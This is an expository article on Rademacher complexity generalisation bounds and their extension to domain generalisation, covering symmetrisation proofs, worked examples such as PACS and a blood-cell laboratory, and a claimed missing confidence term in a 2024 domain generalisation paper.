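# Rademacher complexity bounds on performance in unseen domains

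## From unseen examples to unseen distributions: the background

Machine learning systems learn a rule from examples, and people then apply that rule to new cases. Statistical learning theory, a branch of mathematics, studies how much the rule's performance can differ between the two. Its typical result is a generalisation bound, an inequality showing that the error on new data is at most the error on the training data plus a penalty for the model's flexibility. Rademacher complexity is one measure of that flexibility, roughly how well a set of candidate rules can match random plus and minus signs.

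The classical bounds assume that new data come from the same probability distribution as the training data. This assumption often fails, for example when a hospital buys a new scanner or a classifier trained on photos is given a pencil drawing. Domain generalisation is the problem of training on several distributions, called domains, to predict well on a domain absent from the training data. The bounds for this problem reuse the classical tools, so this section covers the classical case first.

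### Risk, and why a low training error can mean nothing

A predictor $f$ takes an input $x$, say an image, and returns a number whose sign is its guess at the label $y$, which is $-1$ or $+1$. A loss $\ell(f(x),y)$ measures how wrong the guess is. The zero–one loss is 1 for a wrong sign and 0 for a right one. Theorists often use the ramp loss instead, which is also 1 for a wrong sign but falls linearly from 1 to 0 as $yf(x)$ rises from 0 to 1. The ramp loss is continuous, and it is never smaller than the zero–one loss, so an upper bound on the average ramp loss is also an upper bound on the error rate.

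The risk of $f$ is its average loss on the distribution $P$ that produces the data:

$$L_P(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\;\ell(f(x),y).$$

Nobody can compute this, because nobody knows $P$. The computable stand-in is the empirical risk, the average loss on a sample $S$ of $m$ independent draws from $P$:

$$\hat L_S(f)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\ell(f(x_i),y_i).$$

A learning algorithm chooses a predictor from a set $F$, called the hypothesis class. The simplest algorithm, empirical risk minimisation (ERM), chooses the predictor in $F$ with the lowest empirical risk.

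For a predictor chosen before the data are seen, the empirical risk is an unbiased estimate of the risk, and it becomes more accurate as $m$ grows. ERM uses the data to choose its predictor, favouring those that happen to do well on this sample, so the empirical risk of its choice is no longer an unbiased estimate. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, in *Understanding Machine Learning*, describe a naive spam filter that memorises every e-mail its user has marked as spam and looks up each new message in that list. It makes no mistakes on old mail but cannot tell whether a message it has never seen is spam.

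Suppose that each label is a fair coin toss, independent of the input, and that $F$ contains every possible function. As long as no input occurs twice, some function in $F$ gets every training label right. ERM finds one, with an empirical risk of 0, but its error rate on new inputs is one half. More data doesn't help, because $F$ also contains a function that fits every label in a larger sample.

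A useful guarantee therefore has to cover the largest gap between risk and empirical risk over the whole class, $\sup_{f\in F}\,(L_P(f)-\hat L_S(f))$, where "sup" means the least upper bound. *Rademacher Complexity*, a set of lecture notes (Sutherland, 2025), shows that if this gap is at most $\varepsilon$ on average over samples, then so is the excess risk of ERM, the amount by which its risk exceeds that of the best predictor in the class. On average, the risk of the ERM predictor is at most $\varepsilon$ above its empirical risk. Its empirical risk is no higher than that of the best predictor, because ERM minimises empirical risk over the class. The best predictor does not depend on the sample, so its empirical risk equals its risk on average.

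### How well a class can fit noise

The coin-toss example also suggests how to find it. If a class can fit random labels, a good fit to real labels is weak evidence. Rademacher complexity turns this into a number. Take the inputs $x_1,\dots,x_m$, toss a fair coin for each to get signs $\sigma_1,\dots,\sigma_m$ equal to $+1$ or $-1$, and look for the predictor whose outputs agree best with the signs. The empirical Rademacher complexity is the average agreement over all sign patterns:

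$$\hat{\mathfrak R}_S(F)=\mathbb{E}_{\sigma}\;\sup_{f\in F}\;\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sigma_i f(x_i).$$

Its average over samples is the Rademacher complexity $\mathfrak R_m(F)$.

Two small cases show the lowest and highest values of the complexity. If $F$ contains a single predictor whose outputs on two inputs are $+1$ and $-1$, the four sign patterns $(+,+)$, $(+,-)$, $(-,+)$ and $(-,-)$ give agreements of 0, 1, $-1$ and 0, which average to a complexity of 0. The same holds for any single predictor and any $m$, since each random sign is as likely to match the predictor's output as to oppose it. If $F$ is instead rich enough to produce every pattern of plus and minus ones on the sample, some predictor matches any given set of random signs, so the sum is always $m$, and the agreement and the complexity are both 1.

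Most classes fall between these two extremes. One example is a class of two predictors, one that always returns $+1$ and one that always returns $-1$. On two inputs, the first matches the pattern $(+,+)$ and the second matches $(-,-)$, each scoring 1. Both score 0 on the other two patterns, so the complexity is one half. On 100 random signs, the better predictor gains only from the slight imbalance between $+1$s and $-1$s, and the complexity drops to about 0.08.

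For predictors with outputs $\pm1$, the agreement equals 1 minus twice the error rate on the random labels, so the complexity is 1 minus twice the average error that ERM would reach on such labels. This means the complexity can in principle be measured. Bartlett and Mendelson (2002) proved in *Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities* that one sample and one set of random labels give a good estimate when $m$ is large. But measuring the complexity requires finding the best-fitting predictor, which is computationally hard for some classes, as the chapter *Rademacher Complexity and VC-Dimension* of the textbook *Foundations of Machine Learning* notes. Theorists usually bound the complexity by a formula instead.

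Linear predictors have a particularly clean formula. Let $f(x)=w\cdot x$, where the weight vector $w$ has length at most $B$ and every input has length at most 1. The agreement is then the product of $w$ with the vector $\sum_i\sigma_i x_i$, divided by $m$. That product is largest when $w$ points the same way as the vector, so it is at most $B$ times the vector's length. How long is the vector? Its squared length expands into the terms $\lVert x_i\rVert^2$ plus cross terms that each carry a factor $\sigma_i\sigma_j$. The cross terms average to zero because the coins are independent. What remains is at most $m$, so the average length is at most $\sqrt m$, and

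$$\hat{\mathfrak R}_S(F)\;\le\;\frac{B\sqrt m}{m}\;=\;\frac{B}{\sqrt m}.$$

The limit on the complexity does not depend on the number of dimensions, so a linear classifier with a million weights can be simpler in this sense than one with ten, if its weight vector is short enough. Halving $B$ or quadrupling the number of examples halves the limit.

Bounds on risk involve the complexity of the losses, written $\ell\circ F$, which is defined in the same way but with $\ell(f(x_i),y_i)$ in place of $f(x_i)$. For the zero–one loss and outputs $\pm1$, the losses have exactly half the complexity of the predictors. For a loss that changes at most $M$ times as fast as the prediction (an $M$-Lipschitz loss), the complexity of the losses is at most $M$ times that of the predictors, by Talagrand's lemma. The ramp loss has $M=1$, so the linear formula also applies to it.

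Papers define Rademacher complexity with different constants, which matters when comparing theorems. Bartlett and Mendelson's original definition has an extra factor of 2 and an absolute value around the sum. With the absolute value, a single predictor no longer has complexity exactly zero. According to Sutherland, the version above, which has neither, is more common today.

### The bound for a single distribution

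With these definitions the standard result takes one line. Suppose that the loss lies between 0 and 1, and choose a small probability $\delta$ of being misled by an unlucky sample. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every $f$ in $F$ satisfies

$$L_P(f)\;\le\;\hat L_S(f)\;+\;2\,\mathfrak R_m(\ell\circ F)\;+\;\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

The result goes back to Bartlett and Mendelson. Their statement has no factor of 2 in front of the complexity because their definition of complexity already includes it. The last term, the confidence term, depends on $m$ and $\delta$ and is the same for every hypothesis class.

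For linear predictors with $B=5$, the ramp loss, 10,000 examples and $\delta=0.05$, the complexity is at most 0.05. The bound doubles this to 0.1 and adds a confidence term of about 0.012, so the risk is at most about 0.11 above the training loss. With 100 examples, the doubled complexity alone reaches 1, the largest possible loss, and the bound is vacuous. For the class of all classifiers, the bound is vacuous however many examples there are. The complexity of that class is always 1, which the zero–one loss halves and the bound doubles again, so the upper limit on the error rate is never below 100 per cent.

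The proof has two tools, and both return in the proofs for new domains.

The confidence term comes from McDiarmid's inequality. If replacing the $i$-th of $m$ independent draws changes a quantity computed from them by at most $c_i$, then the quantity exceeds its average by $t$ or more with probability at most $\exp(-2t^2/\sum_i c_i^2)$. Here the quantity is the largest gap between risk and empirical risk. Replacing one example changes one of the $m$ losses by at most 1, so the gap changes by at most $1/m$, however rich the class is. Setting $c_i=1/m$ and the probability bound to $\delta$, then solving for $t$, gives the confidence term $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2m)}$.

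The proof bounds the remaining term, the average of the largest gap, by symmetrisation. It introduces a hypothetical second sample of $m$ examples from $P$, called a ghost sample. A predictor's risk is its expected average loss on the ghost sample, so the gap becomes a comparison between two samples. Choosing the worst predictor after seeing both samples cannot make the average gap smaller, so the result is still an upper bound. Each $i$-th real example is then paired with the $i$-th ghost example. Because both are independent draws from $P$, swapping them leaves the probabilities unchanged but flips the sign of their difference in loss. A fair coin toss can therefore decide whether to swap each pair, which puts a random sign in front of every difference. The expression then splits into a ghost half and a real half, each at most the Rademacher complexity of the losses, which gives the factor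 of 2.

A second form of the bound replaces $\mathfrak R_m$ with the empirical complexity $\hat{\mathfrak R}_S$, which depends only on the data at hand, but its confidence term is larger, $3\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/(2m)}$. Like the gap, the empirical complexity changes by at most $1/m$ when one example changes, so McDiarmid's inequality applies to both. Each application adds a deviation of $\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/(2m)}$, and the deviation for the complexity counts twice because the complexity is doubled in the bound, which gives the factor of 3.

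*Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity* (Sonoda, Mizuno and colleagues, 2025) gives the theorem's full proof, along with the formula for linear predictors, in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Textbooks tend to assume that the largest gap has a well-defined probability distribution, but this is not obvious for an infinite class. Sonoda and colleagues proved it for predictors that are bounded and vary continuously with their parameters, under mild conditions on the parameter space.

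### When the distribution changes

Everything so far concerns new examples from the same $P$. *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a spam filter that learns properly from a user's work mailbox, and whose settings the user then copies to a home computer. Private messages differ from the work mail it learned from, and it marks many of them as spam. The filter has not memorised anything, and its risk on work mail may be low, but the bound does not apply to home mail.

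*Deeper, Broader and Artier Domain Generalization* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2017) introduced PACS, an image collection that is now a standard test bed for the problem. It has 9,991 images in seven categories, such as dog, guitar and house, and four domains: photos, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. The categories are the same in every domain, but their appearance changes. A sketch of a dog, for example, has no colour or fur. Earlier collections used only photographs, with domains that differed in the camera or in how people had gathered the images. Li, Yang and colleagues argued that generalizing across such domains was too easy, and poorly motivated because photographs, unlike sketches, are plentiful. Models are usually trained on three of the PACS domains and tested on the fourth. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives the example of training a model on photos, paintings and cartoons,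 then having it classify sketches.

No theorem can guarantee performance on sketches without assuming some link between them and the other three domains. The usual assumption is that all the domains come from one distribution $E$ over domains, called the environment. First, $n$ training domains $P_1,\dots,P_n$ are drawn independently from $E$, and then $m$ examples are drawn from each, $mn$ in all. The test domain is one more draw from $E$. Blanchard, Deshmukh and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Generalization by Marginal Transfer Learning*, credit this two-stage model to papers by Baxter from 1997 and 2000.

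Their own example fits the idea of domains as random draws better than PACS does. A laboratory that diagnoses blood diseases measures many properties of each cell in a patient's sample, and an expert marks by hand which cells are of the relevant type. Each patient is a domain, with a distribution of cells that varies for biological and technical reasons. The laboratory wants to use its archive of marked samples from past patients to mark the next patient's cells automatically. Patients are plausibly random draws from a population, but it is less clear whether PACS domains such as paintings and sketches are random draws from anything.

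The quantity to control is the transfer risk, the expected loss on a new domain averaged over all the domains that the environment could supply:

$$L_E(f)=\mathbb{E}_{P\sim E}\;L_P(f).$$

The transfer risk is an average over domains, so it can be low even when a predictor does badly in one of them. A predictor with a risk of 0.02 in nine domains out of ten and 0.5 in the tenth has a transfer risk of 0.068 if all ten are equally likely. The corresponding empirical risk is the average of the $n$ empirical risks on the training domains. As before, ERM minimises this empirical risk, without using information about which domain each example came from.

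*Finding lost DG* (Li, Gouk and Hospedales, 2022) and *On the Limitations of General Purpose Domain Generalisation Methods* (Gouk, Bohdal and colleagues, 2024) are the two versions of the work at the centre of this subject. Both use this setting, with $n$ training domains and $m$ examples in each. Both assume equal numbers per domain for convenience, and Gouk and colleagues note that similar results hold without this assumption. In PACS with one domain left out, $n$ is 3 and $m$ averages about 2,500.

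The single-distribution bound does not apply to the pooled $mn$ examples when $m>1$, because examples from the same domain are not independent draws from the mixture of all domains. In the extreme case where every image in a domain is a copy of the first, $mn$ images carry no more information than $n$. If $m=1$, each example comes from its own freshly drawn domain, so the $n$ examples are independent draws from the mixture, the transfer risk is the ordinary risk on that mixture, and the bound holds with $n$ in place of $m$. For larger $m$, the proof fails when it exchanges single examples with a ghost sample. A ghost of the whole training set has its own freshly drawn domains, so exchanging one real image for its ghost might put a photograph into a folder of sketches, which two-stage sampling would not produce. A proof for new domains has to exchange whole domains as well as single examples.

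## Proving an upper bound for domains never seen

A training set for domain generalisation involves two kinds of luck: which domains turn up, and which examples turn up within each of them. Li and colleagues bound the two separately, each with the classical tools, and add the results. Write $\hat L(f)$ for the empirical risk over all $mn$ training examples. In their Theorem 1 they proved that, for a loss between 0 and 1, with probability at least $1-2\delta$ every $f$ in $F$ satisfies

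$$L_E(f)\;\le\;\hat L(f)+\Big[2\,\hat{\mathfrak R}_{mn}(\ell\circ F)+3\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/(2mn)}\Big]+\Big[2\,\hat{\mathfrak R}_{n}(\ell\circ F)+3\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/(2n)}\Big].$$

Here $\hat{\mathfrak R}_{mn}$ is the empirical complexity on all the training examples, and $\hat{\mathfrak R}_{n}$ is the empirical complexity on a much smaller set containing one example from each training domain.

The right-hand side comes from applying the classical bound twice. For a single distribution and $m$ examples, the penalty was $2\hat{\mathfrak R}_S+3\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/(2m)}$. Replacing $m$ with $mn$ gives the penalty for new examples from the training domains, and replacing it with $n$ gives the penalty for new domains. Each bound fails with probability at most $\delta$, so both hold with probability at least $1-2\delta$. The theorem also assumes a 1-Lipschitz loss, but the proof never uses this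 assumption. It is needed only to replace the complexity of the losses with that of the predictors, for example to apply the formula for linear classifiers.

Suppose the blood laboratory has 1,000 past patients with 100 marked cells each, and uses linear predictors with $B=1$, inputs of length at most 1 and the ramp loss. With $\delta=0.025$, so that the bound holds with probability at least 0.95, the four penalty terms add up to about 0.22. The two terms that depend on $n$ alone contribute 0.20. Marking ten times as many cells per patient would lower the total only to 0.21, while using ten times as many patients, still with 100 cells each, would lower it to 0.07.

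With fewer than 20 training domains, the last term alone exceeds 1 at this confidence level, so the bound is vacuous for every hypothesis class, even one that contains a single predictor. It is therefore vacuous on PACS, which has three training domains.

### Splitting the gap

The proof places a third quantity between the transfer risk and the empirical risk, namely the average true risk on the $n$ training domains. Nobody can compute it, but it separates the two kinds of luck:

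$$L_E(f)-\hat L(f)=\underbrace{L_E(f)-\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}L_{P_j}(f)}_{\text{domain-level gap}}\;+\;\underbrace{\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}L_{P_j}(f)-\hat L(f)}_{\text{example-level gap}}.$$

Suppose a cell classifier has a transfer risk of 0.30. Its true risk averages 0.22 on the patients in the archive, because their samples are easier than most, and its loss averages 0.20 on the cells the expert marked. The domain-level gap is 0.08 and the example-level gap is 0.02. Marking more cells from the same patients would shrink only the example-level gap.

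The guarantee has to cover whichever predictor the algorithm picks, so the proof uses the largest value of each gap over $F$. Adding these two values gives a valid upper bound, since their sum is at least as large as the largest combined gap of any single predictor. The bound may be looser than necessary, because the predictor with the largest domain-level gap need not have the largest example-level gap.

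### New examples from the training domains

With the $n$ training domains held fixed, the $mn$ examples are independent, though they do not all have the same distribution. McDiarmid's inequality still applies because it does not require identical distributions. Replacing one example by another from the same domain changes one of the $mn$ losses by at most 1, and so changes the largest example-level gap by at most $1/(mn)$. Therefore, with probability at least $1-\delta/2$, this gap exceeds its average by no more than $\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/(2mn)}$.

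Symmetrisation also goes through, because the ghost sample now comes from the same $n$ domains as the real one, with $m$ ghost examples from each. An exchange swaps a photograph for a photograph or a sketch for a sketch, so no photograph ends up in a folder of sketches. Each of the $mn$ pairs gets its own coin. The average of the largest gap is therefore at most twice the average of $\hat{\mathfrak R}_{mn}(\ell\circ F)$. McDiarmid's inequality, again with changes of $1/(mn)$, lets the proof replace this average by the complexity of the actual sample, which costs another $2\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/(2mn)}$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every $f$ in $F$ then satisfies

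$$\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}L_{P_j}(f)\;\le\;\hat L(f)+2\,\hat{\mathfrak R}_{mn}(\ell\circ F)+3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2mn}}.$$

This is true for every possible set of training domains, so it remains true when the domains are random.

### New domains

The domain-level gap is the difference between the average risk over the whole environment and the average risk over $n$ domains from it. This gap involves no sampled examples, but the classical argument still applies if we treat each domain as an example and its risk $L_P(f)$ as the loss.

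The training domains are independent draws from $E$. Replacing one of them changes one of the $n$ risks by at most 1, so it changes the largest gap by at most $1/n$. McDiarmid's inequality then shows that, with probability at least $1-\delta/2$, the largest gap exceeds its average by no more than $\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/(2n)}$. This term does not depend on the number of examples per domain, because even a domain with a million examples is a single draw from $E$.

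To bound the average, the proof imagines $n$ further domains $Q_1,\dots,Q_n$ from the same environment. The transfer risk of $f$ is its expected average risk on these ghost domains. Since $P_j$ and $Q_j$ are independent draws from $E$, exchanging them leaves all probabilities unchanged and flips the sign of $L_{Q_j}(f)-L_{P_j}(f)$. One coin $\sigma_j$ per domain decides whether to exchange the pair. In symbols,

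$$\mathbb{E}\sup_{f\in F}\Big(L_E(f)-\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}L_{P_j}(f)\Big)\;\le\;\mathbb{E}\sup_{f\in F}\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\sigma_j\big(L_{Q_j}(f)-L_{P_j}(f)\big)\;\le\;2\,\mathfrak R^{E}_{n}(\ell\circ F),$$

where the last expression contains the domain-level complexity,

$$\mathfrak R^{E}_{n}(\ell\circ F)=\mathbb{E}_{P_1,\dots,P_n}\,\mathbb{E}_{\sigma}\,\sup_{f\in F}\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\sigma_jL_{P_j}(f).$$

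Both inequalities hold for the same reasons as in the proof for a single distribution.

The domain-level complexity measures how well the class can match random signs by doing well in some domains and badly in others. For example, suppose one predictor has risks 0 and 1 in two domains, and another has risks 1 and 0. For the sign patterns $(+,+)$, $(+,-)$, $(-,+)$ and $(-,-)$, the best agreement is $\tfrac12$, $\tfrac12$, $\tfrac12$ and $-\tfrac12$, respectively, so the average is $\tfrac14$. If both predictors had a risk of 0.3 in both domains, the average would be zero, however much they disagreed about individual inputs.

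This quantity has one practical defect. It depends on the true risks $L_{P_j}(f)$, which nobody can observe. The last step of the proof replaces it with something observable. Each risk is an expectation over one random example, $L_{P_j}(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x_j,y_j)\sim P_j}\,\ell(f(x_j),y_j)$, and the proof moves this expectation outside the supremum:

$$\mathfrak R^{E}_{n}(\ell\circ F)\;\le\;\mathbb{E}\;\sup_{f\in F}\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\sigma_j\,\ell(f(x_j),y_j).$$

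On the left, the maximum is attained by one predictor for each set of domains and signs, and that predictor's agreement is averaged over all examples the domains could supply. On the right, the predictor can change with every draw of the $n$ examples, so the right-hand side is at least as large. It is the ordinary Rademacher complexity on $n$ examples, with one example per domain.

This step can make the bound much looser. Suppose that all domains are identical, that a fixed rule gives labels from inputs, that inputs never repeat, and that $F$ contains every classifier. With 100 domains and the zero–one loss, the domain-level complexity is about 0.04, because each classifier has the same risk in every domain and its risks can correlate with the random signs only through the slight imbalance between plus and minus. The complexity on one example per domain is one half, because for any pattern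 of 100 signs, some classifier's losses match it exactly. The bound includes twice this complexity, which is 1, the maximum possible loss, so it is vacuous even though identical domains pose no transfer problem.

The last step uses McDiarmid's inequality to replace the average complexity with the observed value $\hat{\mathfrak R}_n(\ell\circ F)$. Replacing a domain together with its example changes the complexity on $n$ examples by at most $1/n$, so this step adds $2\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/(2n)}$ to the bound and brings the domain-level confidence term to $3\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/(2n)}$. The whole proof applies McDiarmid's inequality four times, and each application fails with probability at most $\delta/2$, so the total probability of failure is at most $2\delta$.

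### The excess risk of ERM

The same ingredients limit how far ERM can fall short of the best predictor in the class. Let $\hat f$ be the predictor that ERM chooses and $f^*$ the predictor in $F$ with the lowest transfer risk. As in the case of a single distribution, the average excess risk is at most the average of the largest gap over $F$, because ERM minimises the empirical risk and $f^*$ does not depend on the training data. That gap splits into a domain-level and an example-level part, so the two averages from the proof above give the limit:

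$$\mathbb{E}\,L_E(\hat f)-L_E(f^*)\;\le\;2\,\mathbb{E}\,\hat{\mathfrak R}_{mn}(\ell\circ F)+2\,\mathfrak R^{E}_{n}(\ell\circ F).$$

Gouk and colleagues give the result in this form. The corresponding corollary by Li and colleagues uses the complexities observed on the training data, so it has confidence terms for both levels, with a factor of 2 instead of 3. The factor is smaller by one because the corollary concerns the average excess risk, so the deviation of the gap itself is not included.

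For linear predictors and the ramp loss, the limit is $2B/\sqrt{mn}+2B/\sqrt n$. Norm-limited neural networks and many other classes behave similarly, and both versions of the paper give the rate as

$$O\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{mn}}+\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\right).$$

The first fraction is never larger than the second, so the rate is $1/\sqrt n$ up to a factor of 2. With 1,000 patients, 100 cells each and $B=1$, the expected excess risk is at most 0.07, and 0.063 of that comes from the number of patients. As $n$ grows, ERM approaches the best predictor in the class even if each domain supplies only one example, although ERM does not use information about which domain an example came from.

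The results so far concern the average risk over new domains. For a single new domain, Li and colleagues add a second theorem, based on a one-sided version of Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a quantity can lie far above its mean, given its variance. A predictor's risk lies between 0 and 1, so its variance across domains is at most its transfer risk. If $A$ is an upper bound on the transfer risk, then the risk on a new domain is at most $A+\sqrt{A(1-\kappa)/\kappa}$ with probability at least $1-\kappa$. For $A=0.01$ and $\kappa=0.1$, this bound is 0.31.

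Markov's inequality gives a lower limit, $A/\kappa$, or 0.1 in the same example, using only the fact that a risk is never negative. Markov's limit is lower whenever the Chebyshev-type limit is below 1. The variance argument is useful only with separate evidence that the predictor's risk varies little between domains. In *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025) address the stronger goal directly, asking how many training domains a learner needs to keep its error below a set threshold on nearly every new domain.

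### What the proof assumes about the domains

The domain-level argument uses independence twice, in McDiarmid's inequality and in the exchange of training domains with ghost domains. The exchange also requires the test domain to come from the same environment as the training domains. If all 1,000 patients in an archive were examined with one faulty machine, and future patients will be examined with another, the theorem offers no guarantee. The theorem also doesn't apply if the training domains are dependent. In the extreme case where all $n$ domains are copies of one draw from $E$, the archive effectively contains one domain, and no one could claim a better bound than the one with $n=1$.

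The proof doesn't restrict how domains may differ. Many analyses assume covariate shift, where domains differ in how common inputs are but share the same labelling rule. Li and colleagues explicitly allow the inputs, the labelling rule or both to change. Gouk and colleagues state their version for covariate shift, but their upper bound doesn't depend on it either. The assumption matters for their lower bounds, because a lower bound is stronger if it holds even for a narrower set of problems.

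The theorem limits the difference between training and transfer performance even when domains contradict each other, but it does not guarantee that a good predictor exists. Suppose that half the domains use some labelling rule and the other half use its exact opposite on the same inputs. A predictor with an error rate of $e$ in one kind of domain has an error rate of $1-e$ in the other, so every predictor has a transfer risk of one half. With many training domains, roughly half will be of each kind, so the training error of any predictor will be close to one half and the bound will correctly exceed one half. ERM has an excess risk of zero in this case, because no predictor does better.

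With few training domains, training error can understate transfer risk. If $n=4$, all four training domains use the same rule with probability $1/8$. A rich enough class then reaches zero training error while its transfer risk stays at one half. The domain-level terms have to account for such draws, however many examples each domain has.

### A missing term in the 2024 version

Gouk and colleagues state their upper bound, Theorem 2, in two forms. The first concerns averages:

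$$\mathbb{E}\sup_{f\in F}\big(L_E(f)-\hat L(f)\big)\;\le\;2\,\mathbb{E}\,\hat{\mathfrak R}_{mn}(\ell\circ F)+2\,\mathfrak R^{E}_{n}(\ell\circ F).$$

The upper bound follows from the two symmetrisation arguments above. It is tighter than the corresponding bound with one example per domain because it keeps the domain-level complexity.

The second form is meant to hold with probability at least $1-\delta$ for every $f$ in $F$, using quantities that a user can compute:

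$$L_E(f)\;\le\;\hat L(f)+2\,\hat{\mathfrak R}_{mn}(\ell\circ F)+\frac2m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\hat{\mathfrak R}_{S^i}(\ell\circ F)+5\sqrt{\frac{\ln(3/\delta)}{2mn}}.$$

The set $S^i$ contains the $i$-th example from every training domain, so the sum averages the complexity over $m$ sets of $n$ examples each. The last term is the only confidence term, and it shrinks with the total number of examples $mn$. The inequality fails to account for the chance of drawing unrepresentative domains.

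A class with a single predictor, which always predicts $+1$, is a counterexample to the inequality. Suppose half the domains in the environment contain only inputs labelled $+1$, and the other half contain only inputs labelled $-1$. One rule gives the labels in all domains, so this is covariate shift, as the theorem requires. The predictor is always right in half the domains and always wrong in the rest, so its transfer risk under the zero–one loss is one half. Both complexity terms are zero, because a class with only one predictor cannot fit random signs.

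Now take $n=4$, $m=1000$ and $\delta=0.05$. The stated margin is $5\sqrt{\ln 60/8000}$, or about 0.11. The empirical risk depends only on how many of the four training domains are of the bad kind:

| Bad domains among four | Draws out of 16 | Empirical risk | Stated upper limit | True transfer risk | Does the bound hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.5 | no |
| 1 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.5 | no |
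| 2 | 6 | 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.5 | yes |
| 3 | 4 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.5 | yes |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1.11 | 0.5 | yes |

The bound fails in 5 of 16 equally likely draws, or 31 per cent of the time, but the theorem allows at most 5 per cent. Adding examples doesn't prevent these failures. With a million examples per domain, the stated margin falls to 0.004 and the bound still fails in the same five draws. Adding domains doesn't fix the bound either if $m$ is large enough to make the margin negligible. With 100 domains, the bound then fails whenever fewer than 50 are bad, which happens 46 per cent of the time.

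The error is in the paper's appendix, where the proof moves from averages to probabilities. Gouk and colleagues first show that the largest domain-level gap is, on average, at most twice the domain-level complexity. They then add this limit to the high-probability bound for the example-level gap, as if the limit applied to the domain-level gap itself and not just to its average. In the counterexample, the average gap and the domain-level complexity are both zero, but the actual gap is one half when all four domains are good and one quarter when three are. The 2024 proof omits the application of McDiarmid's inequality over domains that the 2022 proof includes at this point.

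The proof contains a related slip a few lines later, where it replaces the domain-level complexity with the observed average over the sets $S^i$. It applies McDiarmid's inequality with changes of $1/(mn)$, as though all $mn$ examples were independent. They are independent only if the domains are fixed. When the domains are random, examples from the same domain share a draw from $E$, so only the $n$ whole training sets are independent. Replacing one of these sets can change the average complexity by as much as $1/n$.

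Both repairs add a term of order $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/n}$. A careful version of them gives the confidence terms $3\sqrt{\ln(4/\delta)/(2mn)}$ and $3\sqrt{\ln(4/\delta)/(2n)}$. These match the terms in the 2022 theorem once $\delta$ is rescaled so that the total probability of failure is $\delta$. In the counterexample, the restored domain-level term is about 2.2, far above the largest possible loss. A tighter analysis could reduce this term, but not by enough to make the bound informative. The draw with four good domains has probability $1/16$, which is more than 5 per cent, so any margin valid at this confidence level must be at least one half.

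The error does not affect the excess-risk bound for ERM, which relies only on the form for averages. However, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) restate the faulty inequality, with its single confidence term, in *Extending Rademacher Complexity-Based Generalization Theory to Domain Generalization* and use it as the starting point for their own curvature-based bound.

### Earlier bounds

The two-level argument is older than either version of the paper. *Generalizing from Several Related Classification Tasks to a New Unlabeled Sample* (Blanchard, Lee and Scott, 2011) introduced the problem and proved a bound for kernel methods, which predict by comparing a new input with the training inputs through a similarity function. Its predictors also use the unlabelled inputs of the test domain as a group, so the bound includes an extra term for estimating each domain's input distribution from $m$ examples.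 The rest of the proof separates the sampling of examples from the sampling of domains and gives a confidence term of order $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/n}$. *A Generalization Error Bound for Multi-class Domain Generalization* (Deshmukh, Lei and colleagues, 2019) extended the bound to many classes, with a penalty that grows only logarithmically in the number of classes for common losses. Its appendix already contains the domain-level argument of the 2022 proof, including the single sign per domain and the expectation outside the supremum. *Domain Generalization via Multidomain Discriminant Analysis* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) treated kernel methods that first transform the inputs to make domains look alike. Its bound has separate confidence terms for examples and for domains, of the same order as those in the 2022 theorem.

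Li and colleagues present their theorem as an advance on results that either cover only particular model classes, such as kernel machines, or make strong assumptions about how domains resemble each other. One earlier result does neither. In the journal version of their work, published in 2021, Blanchard and colleagues proved a Rademacher bound for any class of predictors with a bounded loss, before turning to kernels. For predictors that use only the input $x$ and a loss between 0 and 1, the one-sided version of their argument shows that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every $f$ in $F$ satisfies

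$$L_E(f)\;\le\;\hat L(f)+2\,\mathfrak R_{n}(\ell\circ F)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where $\mathfrak R_n$ is the average complexity on one example per domain.

The proof treats each domain's whole training set as one random object. These $n$ training sets are independent, and replacing one changes the empirical risk by at most $1/n$, so a single application of McDiarmid's inequality covers the random choice of both domains and examples, with no need to split them. Symmetrisation then swaps entire training sets with ghost training sets, each from its own new domain, and puts one random sign in front of each set's average loss. Moving the average over a set's examples outside the supremum leaves one example per domain inside it, as before.

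This older bound is tighter than the 2022 theorem. Replacing the average complexity with the observed one turns the older bound's penalty into $2\hat{\mathfrak R}_n+3\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/(2n)}$, which is exactly the domain-level half of the 2022 penalty. The older bound also holds with probability $1-\delta$ instead of $1-2\delta$, so the 2022 theorem's terms in $mn$ are unnecessary. For the laboratory with 1,000 patients, the total penalty at 95 per cent confidence drops from 0.22 to 0.19.

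The split can still help if the proof stops before replacing each domain with one example. Suppose we use linear predictors with $B=10$ and the ramp loss, and have 100 identical domains with 10,000 examples each. The formula for one example per domain limits the average gap to $2\times10/\sqrt{100}=2$, which is vacuous. Keeping the domain-level complexity limits the average gap to about 0.10, with 0.02 for the examples and at most 0.08 for the domains.

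## What the bound says about fit and complexity

The choice of hypothesis class affects two parts of these upper bounds, the training loss and the complexity penalty, and lowering one usually raises the other. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) explains why. The best predictor in a small class is easy to find but may be weak. A large class is more likely to contain a strong predictor, but also more likely to contain a poor one that happens to do well on the training data.

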